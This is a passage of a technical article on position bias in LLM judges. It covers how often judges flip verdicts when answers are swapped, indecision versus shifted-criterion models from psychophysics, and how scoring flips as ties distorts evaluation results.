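The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show even more clearly why the direction of flips has to be counted. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a proposal for a machine learning experiment and a copy with one methodological flaw, which typically changed about 2% of the text. Over 1,858 pairs, Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations but right in both orders on only 43% of pairs, which implies that it flipped on about 46%. An unbiased judge with 66% accuracy and independent noise on each call would be right in both orders on 44% of pairs and flip on 45%,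 so the totals alone look like noise. But when a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound proposal first, and Ebadian and colleagues report that this effect was especially visible in Opus 4.6.

They also removed pairs that some of the models had solved in both orders, which makes flips more common among the remaining pairs. The stronger Opus 5 and Fable 5 still did much better on the same pairs. Both models were right in both orders on 78% to 79% of pairs and right in 86% to 88% of single presentations, so they flipped on no more than about 20% of pairs.

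In nearly every study that varies the gap in quality between answers, flips are more likely when the gap is narrow. Shi and colleagues found that judges became more consistent as the gap grew. The difference model predicts this, because a bias of fixed size can overturn only a small difference in evidence. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 judges on two sets of answers, one from models of very different ability and one entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Inconsistency was roughly three times as high on the second set, where even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. Human annotators' inconsistency reached 33% on complex tasks.

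Those figures mix bias with noise, and count a tie in only one order as an inconsistency. Feng and colleagues reran two judges ten times and found that their average inconsistency hardly changed. That doesn't rule out noise in individual verdicts, because with 650 questions and 15 pairs per question, a judge that chose every verdict at random would also have a very stable average.

### Which position do judges favour?

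Position bias has no common direction across AI judges. *BayesJudge* reports 908 biased samples for Claude Haiku 4.5 in a swap test on summary comparisons. The judge chose the second position in 794 of them and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far more balanced in the same test.

Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts in Ayyagari's reruns. The tasks were different, so one result can't simply be subtracted from the other, but together they make noise an unlikely explanation for the 794. Norman and colleagues found that the same model strayed only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench, so bias measured on one kind of material is evidently a poor guide to bias on another.

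*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, fitted an order term to the verdicts of eight judges. Most favoured the version labelled B, while Llama-4-Maverick favoured version A. Only GPT-5.4's estimates were compatible with no preference in both conditions tested, although it had the highest flip rate in Mazur's benchmark.

### Identical answers and equally good ones

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran further tests in which a judge compared an answer with itself. They call any verdict except a tie "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

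In one test, three judges each received 40 calls with identical ordinary answers, 40 with two empty answers and 40 with answers made only of spaces. All three declared a tie every time on the ordinary answers, but Llama 3.1 8B named a winner every time the answers were empty or only spaces. Pooling its results across the three kinds of call gives a failure rate of 67%, which would wrongly suggest that it names winners between identical ordinary answers. In a later test, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B compared each of 102 answers from the RewardBench 2 benchmark with a copy of itself, and neither named a winner under either of two prompts. Zero failures in 102 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

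Usami and colleagues also wrote 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same checklist requirements. Each judge saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The table divides the 60 pairs by outcome.

| Judge | Same answer twice | Same position twice | Tie in one order only | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
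| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama names a winner in 100% of its calls, Qwen2.5-14B in 99% and Qwen2.5-32B in 26%. Each figure adds the shares of pairs in the first two columns to half the share in the third, because only one of the two calls names a winner when the tie is one-sided. Llama and Qwen2.5-14B are almost the same by this measure, but their verdicts have very different patterns.

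Llama chose by position on 58 of 60 pairs. It had earlier declared a tie on every pair of identical ordinary texts, probably because it detected the copies, as the DeepSeek and Qwen judges in Gondara and colleagues' study may have done.

Qwen2.5-14B's results are harder to interpret. It made 27 stable choices and 32 positional ones, which is close to what random choice on every call would produce. A judge with real style preferences on half the pairs and a position bias on the other half could produce the same split. Random choice is less likely because the judges ran at a temperature of 0, but only repeated calls or a count of how many of the 32 positional choices went to each position could distinguish the two explanations.

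Qwen2.5-32B changed its verdict between orders on 26 pairs. On 21 of them, it named a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other. On the remaining 5, it reversed its verdict by picking the same position both times. The order was apparently enough to make the judge name a winner in a close case, but rarely enough to reverse its choice. A study would therefore report 26 flips for this judge if it counted every change of verdict, but only 5 if it counted just reversals.

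These small samples from ten constructed tasks show that one rate can cover several kinds of behaviour, but there are too few of them to tell how common each kind is.

### The position or the label?

In an ordinary swap, an answer moves from first place to second and its label changes from A to B, so a judge that favours the first position would give the same verdicts as one that favours the letter A. The two-order equations measure the sum of both effects. That sum is enough to correct a score, but removing the bias from the prompt requires knowing which effect to address.

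Reversing the labels separates position bias from label bias. Suppose being first adds p to an answer's log-odds of being chosen, and being labelled A adds l. With the usual labels, the first answer is labelled A, so it gains p + l relative to a judge with neither bias. When the first answer is labelled B and the second A, the first gains p − l. Half the sum of the two measured biases is p, and half the difference is l.

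The best-known evidence for label bias comes from multiple-choice tests. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who moved the answer options' letters between positions and also removed them. Moving the letters made little difference to how unevenly the models treated the options, but removing them cut the measure of unevenness from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct. The letter chosen most often varied by model. On a balanced set of 1,000 questions, LLaMA-30B chose A 35% of the time and D 16%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, at 32%.

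Other studies that Didenko and colleagues cite found a preference for later options, so the question is unsettled even for multiple choice. Multiple choice is also a different task from judging. Its options are usually short and one of them is correct, whereas a judge reads two long answers and may have to compare their style as well as their content. The older results are a good reason to test judges for label bias, but they don't show how much of a judge's position bias comes from labels.

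In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same pairs from JudgeBench, a set of mostly technical questions, with three sets of labels. The judge flipped on 51% of pairs with the labels X and Y, 70% with A and B, and 78% with 1 and 2. The choice of labels clearly matters, but each label always marked the same position, so this doesn't show whether the judge favored particular symbols or whether some symbols made it rely more on position.

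### The way the verdict is read

Those flip rates also depend on how Villuri and colleagues obtained the verdicts. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. One way to get a verdict is to let the judge write its answer and search the text for its choice. Another, which takes less computation, is to compare the logits of the two labels before the judge writes anything and choose the label with the higher logit.

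Comparing the logits of the two labels works if the judge was about to write a label. But when the labels were X and Y, three Qwen3 judges would have started with something else in at least one order on 12% to 49% of the JudgeBench pairs, even though the prompt asked for exactly one character. The comparison still produces a verdict in these cases, because one logit is always higher.

Villuri and colleagues compared the two methods on 924 such pairs, pooled over the Qwen3 judges and the three sets of labels. The judges flipped on 47.5% of the pairs when they wrote out their answers, and on 89.7% when the verdict came from the first token. The 47.5% rate is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the judges did perform near chance on these pairs. The 89.7% rate is far more than noise could produce, and in 827 of those 829 flips the judge chose whichever answer came first both times.

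That near-unanimity also suggests that the attraction is to the first position, or at least to whichever label the judge read first. If it were to the letter A, it should have weakened when the labels were X and Y or 1 and 2, but it didn't.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller, and in seven of the ten conditions tested it was less than one point. A judge that always picks the first answer and a judge that guesses are both right half the time when every pair appears in both orders. Reading the first token swapped one behavior for the other on the uncommitted pairs, which barely changed accuracy but could inflate measured position bias by as much as 22 points over a whole benchmark.

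Even when a judge's first token is a label, it may not match the final verdict. Some judges opened with one label, reasoned about the answers and then chose the other. This happened on 0% to 5.5% of the committed pairs, depending on the judge.

It is uncertain how far the result extends. The two other judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, nearly always began with a label and produced only 19 uncommitted pairs between them, too few to analyse. All five judges had at most about 8 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models don't expose the logits needed for the test.

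Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass and write no text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested eight of them on the same 439 pairs as the ordinary language models, and all eight had a position bias. Swapping the order of a pair changed the verdict more often than repeating the question did, by 8 percentage points for Jev, one of the least affected, and by 24 for Tev1. Noise can't explain much of this, since six of the eight gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when the question was repeated.

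One of the eight, Clef, is a version of Qwen3.8-27B with further training. Clef's excess was above 8 points, while Qwen3.8-27B stayed at 6 or below when it wrote a short explanation before its verdict. This is consistent with the idea that verdicts without written reasoning are more sensitive to position. But the further training and the form of the request also differed, so we can't tell from the study's design which difference brings the bias back.

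Written reasoning doesn't remove the effect entirely. The models in Ebadian and colleagues' test reasoned before answering, and the order changed the reasoning as well as the verdict. Even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models, especially the Opus ones, reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound proposal came second. Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed version first affects how a model judges the sound one, though they have no clear explanation.

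They also checked whether a judge that was right in only one order had simply picked the first proposal without seeing the flaw. Opus 4.7 compared the stated reasons of the judge, Opus 4.6, with a description of the flaw, and found that the judge had identified it in 92% of these cases. This makes a blind preference for the first position unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the judge chose because of the flaw. The two proposals were almost identical, so a judge that preferred the first for any other reason would have had little else to criticise in the second.

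## Does a flipped verdict mean that the judge is indifferent?

A judge that picks the same position in both orders may have no preference between the answers and choose by position, or it may prefer one answer too weakly to overcome its position bias. Recording the flip as a tie is accurate in the first case but hides the weak preference in the second.

### The case for indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that language models have learned to flip as a strategy for expressing indifference. They studied what models value rather than how models judge answers, but used the same format. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply.

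From the replies they estimated how much each model values each outcome. They treat the value of an outcome x as a noisy quantity with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ{[μ(x) − μ(y)]/√[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]}

Before fitting this model, they pool the replies from both orders. If an AI replies "A" every time, each outcome is chosen half the time, and the pair enters the data as a 50–50 preference.

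Larger models flipped less often, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still flipped on some pairs. When neither outcome was clearly preferred, GPT-4o consistently leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model with no preference has no way to express indifference, so it defaults to a placeholder reply.

Mazeika and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for reading a flip as 50–50. The first is that pooling the orders made the estimated values much better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models. The second is a set of choices by GPT-4o between a car and a sum of money. In both orders, it took the car over $1,000 and took $10,000 over the car. At $3,000 it replied "A" both times. Since GPT-4o clearly had preferences at the higher and lower sums, they conclude that it was expressing a lack of strong opinion in between.

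### A constant bias predicts the same results

GPT-4o could give the answers in the car example without being indifferent between the car and $3,000. Suppose it takes whichever option comes first unless the other is worth more than twice as much, and it values the car at $4,500. It will then take the car over $1,000, and $10,000 over the car, in either order. Between the car and $3,000, it will reply "A" in both orders, even though it values the car at $1,500 more. Under this rule, any value for the car between $2,000 and $5,000 gives the same three results.

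GPT-4o's choices show that its preference responds to the amount of money. This is good evidence against the view, which Mazeika and colleagues also wanted to rebut, that order effects show a model has no real preferences. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o valued the car and $3,000 equally.

Smaller changes in the sum would be a better test of indifference. If GPT-4o valued the car at exactly $3,000, an offer of $3,100 should win in both orders. If it replied "A" in both orders, at $2,500 and again at $3,500, it couldn't value the car equally with both sums, since it presumably prefers $3,500 to $2,500. A "lack of strong opinion" would fit that pattern, but is a looser idea than equal value.

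The argument from fit has a similar problem, because the fitted model has no term for position. For example, suppose a noiseless judge values three outcomes at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and has a bias of 1 towards the first position. The judge flips on both pairs of neighbours, because each gap is smaller than the bias, but prefers the best outcome to the worst in both orders. If the analyst uses only one order per pair, the votes between neighbours depend on which outcome came first, so the model can't predict them from values alone. Pooling the orders turns those votes into 50–50 splits, which the model can fit by placing neighbours close together. The fit improves even though the judge isn't indifferent between any two of the outcomes.

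It would be fairer to compare the pooled data with a model that keeps the orders separate and includes a position term, as Liu and colleagues' model of AI judges does. Even if the model with the position term did better, it would not explain why the judge follows position. The judge might be biased on every pair, or might use position only when it can't decide.

### The indecision model

Psychophysicists had the same dispute earlier. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, start from an inconsistency in standard practice. Researchers who ask people which of two stimuli is stronger often tell them to guess if the two seem equal. Yet researchers analyse the answers with the difference model, which implies that two stimuli never seem equal. When they ask whether those stimuli are the same or different, they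 switch to a model in which people don't notice small differences.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana model the judge as having a zone of indecision. If the evidence for one option is far enough ahead, the judge picks that option. If the difference falls inside the zone, the judge is undecided and guesses when forced to choose, and its guesses may favour one position. In the rival explanation, the difference model with a shifted criterion, the judge always has an opinion but adds a constant to the evidence for one position.

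Let q be the average difference in evidence between the first answer and the second, and s the standard deviation of that difference. Let the zone run from −δ to δ, and let g be the share of undecided cases in which the judge guesses "first". The judge picks the first answer outright with probability Φ[(q − δ)/s]. It is undecided with probability Φ[(q + δ)/s] − Φ[(q − δ)/s], and a share g of those cases also goes to the first answer. Adding the two gives

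P(first) = g × Φ[(q + δ)/s] + (1 − g) × Φ[(q − δ)/s]

If the judge always guesses "first" when undecided, then g = 1 and

P(first) = Φ[(q + δ)/s]

The difference model gives Φ[(q + b)/s], where b is the position bias. When b = δ, this is identical to the formula for an undecided judge that always guesses "first", so that judge cannot be distinguished from one with a shifted criterion using two-option verdicts, however many are collected. Mazeika and colleagues' placeholder hypothesis is the same case with "A" as the guess. When stated precisely, it makes the same predictions as a constant bias.

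When the judge's guesses are mixed, the two models differ in principle, but the difference can be hard to detect. Suppose the zone of indecision extends half a standard deviation either side of zero and the judge guesses "first" in 80% of undecided cases. A model with a shifted criterion and no indecision reproduces this judge's choices to within about half a percentage point at every gap in quality, provided its sensitivity is set 8% lower. Detecting such a small discrepancy at a single gap would take more than 30,000 verdicts. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* describes the same problem in human data, where the two models fit equally well but give meaningfully different estimates of what observers can perceive.

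A wide zone is easier to detect. If it extends two standard deviations on either side, the same judge picks the first answer 67% of the time when that answer is one standard deviation worse and 83% when it is one better. The rate levels off in the middle because the judge is mostly guessing there. A shifted criterion that matches both figures predicts 48% when the first answer is three standard deviations worse, whereas the indecision model predicts 13%. An analyst could see this difference in a modest sample, but only if the pairs cover a wide range of quality gaps.

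The choice of model can also change the answer to a substantive question. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reanalysed an experiment in which two people compared the lengths of vertical and horizontal lines. Orientation is known to affect perceived length. When people had only two possible answers, a model that falsely assumed orientation has no effect was still compatible with the data if it allowed for indecision, but not if it ruled indecision out. When the same people could also report that they were undecided, the model with the false assumption fitted very badly even if it allowed for indecision.

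### What a third response reveals

Letting the judge say that it can't decide exposes the zone directly. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated 2,000 observers in several tasks, with 40 trials at each of 11 stimulus levels in each order. They recovered the edges of the zone reasonably well when "can't decide" was allowed as a third response. With only two responses, their estimates were very poor because many combinations of zone and guessing habit fitted the same data.

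Early results from people favoured guessing as the explanation for order effects. *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) recorded guesses separately in a detection task and found no remaining bias towards either interval. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana got more mixed results when they fitted a model to three people's answers from a contrast detection experiment that offered an "undecided" option. Order made no difference for one person but shifted the answers of the other two in opposite directions. Those two had an off-centre zone of indecision, meaning that they needed different amounts of evidence to choose the first stimulus and the second. Both indecision and a shifted criterion were therefore present.

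An off-centre zone would also explain a pattern in Usami and colleagues' test of equally good answers, where Qwen2.5-32B often picked a winner in one order and gave a tie in the other. Suppose the zone runs from −2 to 1, so the first answer needs a smaller lead to win than the second does, and one answer has a lead of 1.5. That answer wins when it is shown first, because 1.5 is above the zone, but the verdict is a tie when it is shown second, because the difference becomes −1.5, which is inside the zone.

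Another result from that test is a problem for the placeholder hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B chose by position on nearly every pair, even though it was allowed to declare a tie and had done so for identical ordinary texts. A ban on ties therefore can't explain its flips. Perhaps it takes "tie" to mean that the texts are the same, and still uses position to choose between different texts of equal merit. If so, its threshold for saying "tie" is a separate criterion, and a judge that rarely declares a tie may still be undecided.

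### Reversing the question

*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner, 2019) describes a way to test whether a bias lies in what people perceive or in how they respond. Participants saw a striped patch, close to horizontal, and pressed a key to say whether it pointed up or down relative to an imagined mark on the right. Someone who pressed "down" too often might have seen the patch as tilted clockwise or favoured the "down" key.

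On other trials, participants imagined the mark on the left, so the same tilt called for the opposite key. A person who really sees a clockwise tilt then switches keys. A person who favours "down" goes on pressing it. If θ is the true tilt, S the perceptual bias, K the key bias and σ the noise, the two sets of trials give

P(clockwise, mark on right) = Φ[(θ + S − K)/σ]

P(clockwise, mark on left) = Φ[(θ + S + K)/σ]

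One bias keeps its sign and the other changes sign, as with the two orders of a pair, so the researchers could solve for both. Of 32 participants, 30 had a perceptual bias and 15 had a decision bias. In the first experiment, the perceptual biases were on average about three times as large as the decision biases.

Linares and colleagues then asked whether the decision biases looked more like a shifted criterion or like guessing under indecision. They compared the models on 19 data sets with a clear decision bias, some of them from the same person judging patches near horizontal and near vertical. They used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards good fit and penalises each extra parameter. The shifted-criterion model did better in 18 of the 19 sets. It did better in all 19 when compared with a simpler indecision model, in which the indecision zone is centred on zero.

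This is weaker evidence against indecision than it appears from the score. If undecided participants always guessed the same key, both models would fit their data equally well, and the shifted-criterion model would win only because it has fewer parameters. It would beat the full indecision model, which has two more parameters, by 4 points and the simpler one by 2. The result does count against a wide zone of indecision with guesses split between the keys, because that would have produced a visibly different curve. Linares and colleagues also tried adding a tendency to press one key regardless of the evidence, and it did not improve the fit in any case.

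The experiment used one stimulus at a time, so its perceptual biases aren't position biases. A person who sees every patch as tilted clockwise would make the same error about both members of a pair, and the errors would cancel. But researchers can still reverse the response for AI judges by asking which answer is worse as well as which is better. A judge that replies "A" to both questions favours the reply, while a judge that calls A better and B worse is treating the first answer as better. Ebadian and colleagues' finding that order alters a judge's reasoning suggests that some AI judges would show the second pattern. The test wouldn't show whether a judge is indifferent, because an indifferent judge using "A" as a placeholder and a judge with a criterion shifted towards "A" would both reply "A" twice.

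### Preferences that appear at a higher temperature

If a judge's output varies, repeating the question can reveal a preference that a single pair of verdicts may not show. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) used repetition to divide preferences into three kinds. They presented each pair equally often in both orders, at temperature 0, where the output is nearly deterministic, and at temperature 1, where it varies.

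- A preference is robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0 and picks it more than half the time at temperature 1.
- A preference is fragile if the model flips at temperature 0 but picks one option more than half the time at temperature 1.
- The model is indifferent if it flips at temperature 0 and picks each option exactly half the time at temperature 1.

In one example of a fragile preference, a model values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, it picks a when a is first (5.2 to 5.1) and b when b is first (5.3 to 5), so its verdict flips even though it values b more. If temperature 1 adds random noise, spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4, to the value of the first option, the model picks a 62.5% of the time when a is first and b 87.5% of the time when b is first. Over both orders, it picks b 62.5% of the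 time, which reveals the preference.

Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between wall colours for a child's room. Each model judged one pair of colours from each of four tiers of suitability, which made 12 tests. At temperature 0, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every test. At temperature 1, they significantly preferred one of the two colours in eight tests. In three of those eight, an indifferent model would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a lopsided result. Results for CVs were similar. In one comparison, one CV had a 60% chance of beating the other.

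So a flip at temperature 0 doesn't imply that the model values the options equally. The four remaining pairs don't establish indifference either, because each test used only 100 choices, 50 in each order, and a true preference of 55% to 45% would reach significance only about one time in eight. Yin and colleagues also chose pairs in which neither colour consistently won, so the result of eight in 12 can't be generalised to ordinary pairs of answers, where flips may hide larger or smaller differences.

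They treat a fragile preference as a real preference that order distorts, and contrast it with harmless tie-breaking. The indecision model makes that contrast less clear. A judge whose evidence slightly favours b may be undecided without noise, and noise will push it out of the indecision zone towards b more often than towards a. Such a judge would also flip its verdict at temperature 0 and favour b at temperature 1. The experiment therefore rules out equal value for most of the pairs, but not indecision. Whether a 60–40 lean counts as a preference is partly a matter of definition.

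A very strong position bias can hide a preference even at temperature 1. Suppose a judge's log-odds of picking the first option are 6 when the car is first and 4 when the money is first. The judge would choose the car 73% of the time without the position effect, but chooses it only 50.8% of the time over both orders with it. If a researcher asked ten times in each order, as Mazeika and colleagues usually did, the judge would pick the first option all 20 times in about four out of five such experiments.

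### When the favoured position changes

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the direction of the bias depended on how good the options were. All three models favoured the first option in the best tier and the second in the worst, for both colours and CVs. The quality level at which the preference switched varied. With CVs, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first candidate only in the top tier, while Llama 3 8B did so in the top two.

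Neither simple account predicts this, because a constant bias and a fixed placeholder such as "A" should each favour the same position in every tier. Yin and colleagues suggest that the models may compare options with an internal reference point and exaggerate how far the first option lies above or below it. For example, a judge might inflate the first option's distance from the reference by 10%. If both options are 5 units above the reference, the first gains half a unit and wins. If both are 5 units below, the first loses half a unit and the second wins. On this explanation, order changes the evidence the judge compares, so a flip could come from a judge that is neither undecided nor attached to a position. This is a conjecture, and Yin and colleagues note that it doesn't readily explain why two of the models sometimes favoured the middle of three options.

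Because of the reversal, the direction of a flip also gives some information about the quality of the options. In these experiments, flips to the first position tended to come from good options and flips to the second from poor ones. Under the placeholder hypothesis, both would count as indifference.

### Close choices and identical ones

Flips are most common on close choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had seven open-weight models choose between pairs of investment portfolios described by expected return and risk, showing each pair in both orders. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, the models never flipped in 1,260 comparisons. When a higher return came with a higher risk, they flipped on 14%. When a formula fitted to each model's own choices gave the two portfolios equal value, they flipped on 42%.

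The indecision model predicts that pattern as well as the difference model does, because a judge is undecided only when the evidence is close. The last figure is more surprising, because an indifferent model with any constant bias should flip every time. On 58% of these supposedly equal pairs, the models picked the same portfolio in both orders. With the effect of position removed, their preference on these pairs averaged 1.8 in log-odds, enough for an unbiased chooser to pick its favourite about 86% of the time. The formula was only an approximation, and the models often preferred one of two portfolios that it rated as equal. Similarly, a judge may prefer one of two answers that a researcher considers equally good.

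Because Buchanan and Foster could read the models' scores for "A" and "B", they could measure position bias even on pairs where it never changed the choice. Unlike verdicts alone, these scores allow a test of whether the bias is constant or a default reply for undecided cases. A constant bias should add the same amount to the first option's score on easy and hard pairs, while a default reply should add more when the options are close in quality.

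The table gives the size of the position effect in log-odds for five of the models. The figures for identical portfolios are converted from an index of how evenly each model split its probability between two copies, and are lower limits on the average. The last column gives the difference between the largest and smallest average effect when pairs of different portfolios are sorted into thirds by difficulty.

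| Model | Identical portfolios | Different portfolios | Variation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 7.7 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

When the portfolios differed, the effect in Llama 3.1 70B was almost the same on easy and hard pairs, much as a constant bias predicts. This is hard to reconcile with a default reply that the model gives only when it has no preference. But when the portfolios were identical, the effect was roughly three to nine times as large in four of the five models. A natural explanation is that these models also give a default reply when nothing separates the options.

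This is the best support for the indifference hypothesis in these results, but it may not generalise. Identical portfolios are easy to recognise as copies, and a model may treat them differently from two distinct options that it values equally. Gemma 2 9B showed no such jump. The bias of Qwen 3 8B (not in the table) reversed between two selections of portfolio pairs, from 0.30 towards the first option to 0.97 towards the second.

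### Accuracy on flipped pairs

Another apparent sign of indifference is that judges are right about half the time on the pairs they flip, as they would be if they were guessing. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), four small judges compared 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. With the answers in their original order, the judges agreed with the trusted labels on 60% to 69% of the pairs they didn't flip, but on only 47% to 51% of those they did.

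The second range is almost no evidence of whether the judges could tell which answers were right. When a judge flips, it picks a different answer in each order, so exactly one of its two verdicts is right. As Shaik and colleagues point out, its accuracies on flipped pairs in the two orders must therefore sum to 100%, so they always average 50%. If one is 47%, the other is 53%.

A judge's accuracy in a single order depends on how often the dataset puts the better answer first. The judge from the worked example flipped to the first position on 43% of pairs and to the second on 3% when its calls were independent. Among the pairs it flips, it is right about 94% of the time when the better answer comes first and 6% when it comes second. If the original order puts the better answer first in half the pairs, the judge's accuracy on flipped pairs is 50%. If the better answer comes first in 60% of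 pairs, its accuracy is 59%, even though its discriminability is the same.

A more useful test would check how often the judge leans toward the answer favored by the trusted labels on flipped pairs. If the judge reports probabilities, the analyst can average them over the two orders to see which answer it favors. An indifferent judge would favor neither answer, or would match the labels only half the time. If it matched them more often than that, it would be able to discriminate between the answers despite the flipped verdicts.

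The higher accuracy on pairs without a flip is informative because the sum-to-one rule doesn't apply to them. It fits both accounts, since a verdict based on strong evidence usually stays the same after a swap and is more often correct.

Shaik and colleagues also repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, and no verdict changed. Swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. If these judges were undecided on the pairs they flipped, they weren't guessing at random each time. That is expected under the greedy decoding used here, and it doesn't show whether the flips came from a fixed rule for undecided cases or a bias on every pair.

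In their main experiment, they trained a simple classifier on each judge's internal activations just before its first verdict to predict whether that verdict would change after a swap. Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, the classifier ranked the flipped pair as riskier between 62% and 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A classifier that used the judge's stated confidence, its scores for the two labels, its choice and the lengths of the answers did so 51% to 78% of the time. The activation-based classifiers also worked on MT-Bench without retraining.

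If models have learned to use position to express indifference, some internal state should distinguish the pairs on which they are undecided, and these results are consistent with that. But the classifier could equally be detecting that two answers are close in quality or that the question is hard, either of which makes a flip more likely under a constant bias. Shaik and colleagues caution that their method shows only that the information is present, not that the judge uses it. To test whether the judge uses it, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the verdicts stopped following position.

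## What is lost when flipped verdicts are scored as ties?

Under the tie rule, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and a flip counts as a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) recommended this rule as a conservative way to deal with position bias. It also described a more aggressive alternative, which shows each pair once with the answers in random order so that the bias favours neither model over many pairs.

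The rule is popular because it needs only one extra call per pair and no trusted labels or statistical model. It is also cautious. If a judge always picks the first answer, every pair is scored as a tie, so the judge's bias can't decide a winner. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, credits the rule with eliminating systematic position bias, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies it to GPT-5.1's verdicts. A survey, *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), takes a tie to mean that the judge can't confidently tell the answers apart, although a judge can also prefer one answer and still flip.

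An early objection to scoring flipped verdicts as ties came from *JudgeLM* (2023), which describes the rule as a compromise that doubles the computation without making the judge more reliable. The arithmetic supports the claim about reliability, because the bias still changes the score.

### Three ways to score a tie

If the two calls are independent, the judge from the worked example picks the better answer twice on 52.25% of pairs, picks the worse answer twice on 2.25% and flips on 45.5%. Its score depends on how the analyst handles the flips.

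- Counting each tie as half a win gives 52.25 + 22.75 = 75%. This always equals the average accuracy over the two orders.
- Dropping the ties gives 52.25/54.5, or about 96%, but only on the 54.5% of pairs that remain.
- Counting each tie as an error gives 52%. *Amulet* (2025) scores judges this way, with credit only for choosing the better answer in both orders.

The table compares the three scores for the biased judge and an unbiased one under both earlier assumptions about noise. Discriminability (d′) is 1.25 in every column.

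| Treatment of ties | Biased, fresh noise | Biased, noise between items | Unbiased, fresh noise | Unbiased, noise between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win | 75% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Dropped | 96% | 92% | 95% | 81% |
| Error | 52% | 55% | 66% | 81% |
| Pairs left after dropping | 54.5% | 60% | 69% | 100% |

Dropping ties makes the biased judge look better than the unbiased one under either assumption. When each verdict has fresh noise, the score is high because two verdicts must agree. In the logistic model, requiring agreement cancels the position effect but counts the quality effect twice, so the result describes a judge with twice the real sensitivity.

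Counting each flipped verdict as half a win pulls win rates towards 50%. If one model writes the better answer to 90% of prompts, the biased judge gives it a win rate of 70% and the unbiased judge gives it 75%. A reader who saw only those win rates could conclude that the judges disagreed about the model.

You can't tell why a judge flips from the number of ties either. An unbiased judge that makes independent calls and is right 65% of the time also flips on 45.5% of pairs. Its flips split evenly between the positions, while the biased judge's split 43 to 3. The unbiased judge has a d′ of only 0.54 and needs to get better at telling answers apart. The biased judge is already much better at this, and its main problem is position bias.

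Zheng and colleagues counted the direction of flips in one test. When GPT-4 compared pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5, it was consistent on 65% of pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30% and favoured whichever came second on 5%. But their main results combine flips with other ties or leave both out. On MT-Bench's first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of votes when ties and flips were included, and on 85% when they were left out. The paper's well-known finding of over 80% agreement relies on the second method. People's agreement with each other also rose, from 63% to 81%, so the conclusion that GPT-4 matches human agreement holds under both methods.

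Comparisons between judges are more sensitive to whether ties and flips are included. On about 3,060 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, GPT-3.5 83% and Claude 84% when ties and flips were excluded. With them included, agreement was 64%, 54% and 53%. Excluding ties and flips hid much of the difference between the judges because it left 1,944 votes for GPT-4 but only 1,475 for Claude.

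### Ties that no judge declared

If judges can declare ties themselves, scoring flipped verdicts as ties mixes the two. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in both orders. Under this rule, the share of ties ranged from 11.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 22.1% for GPT-6 Luna.

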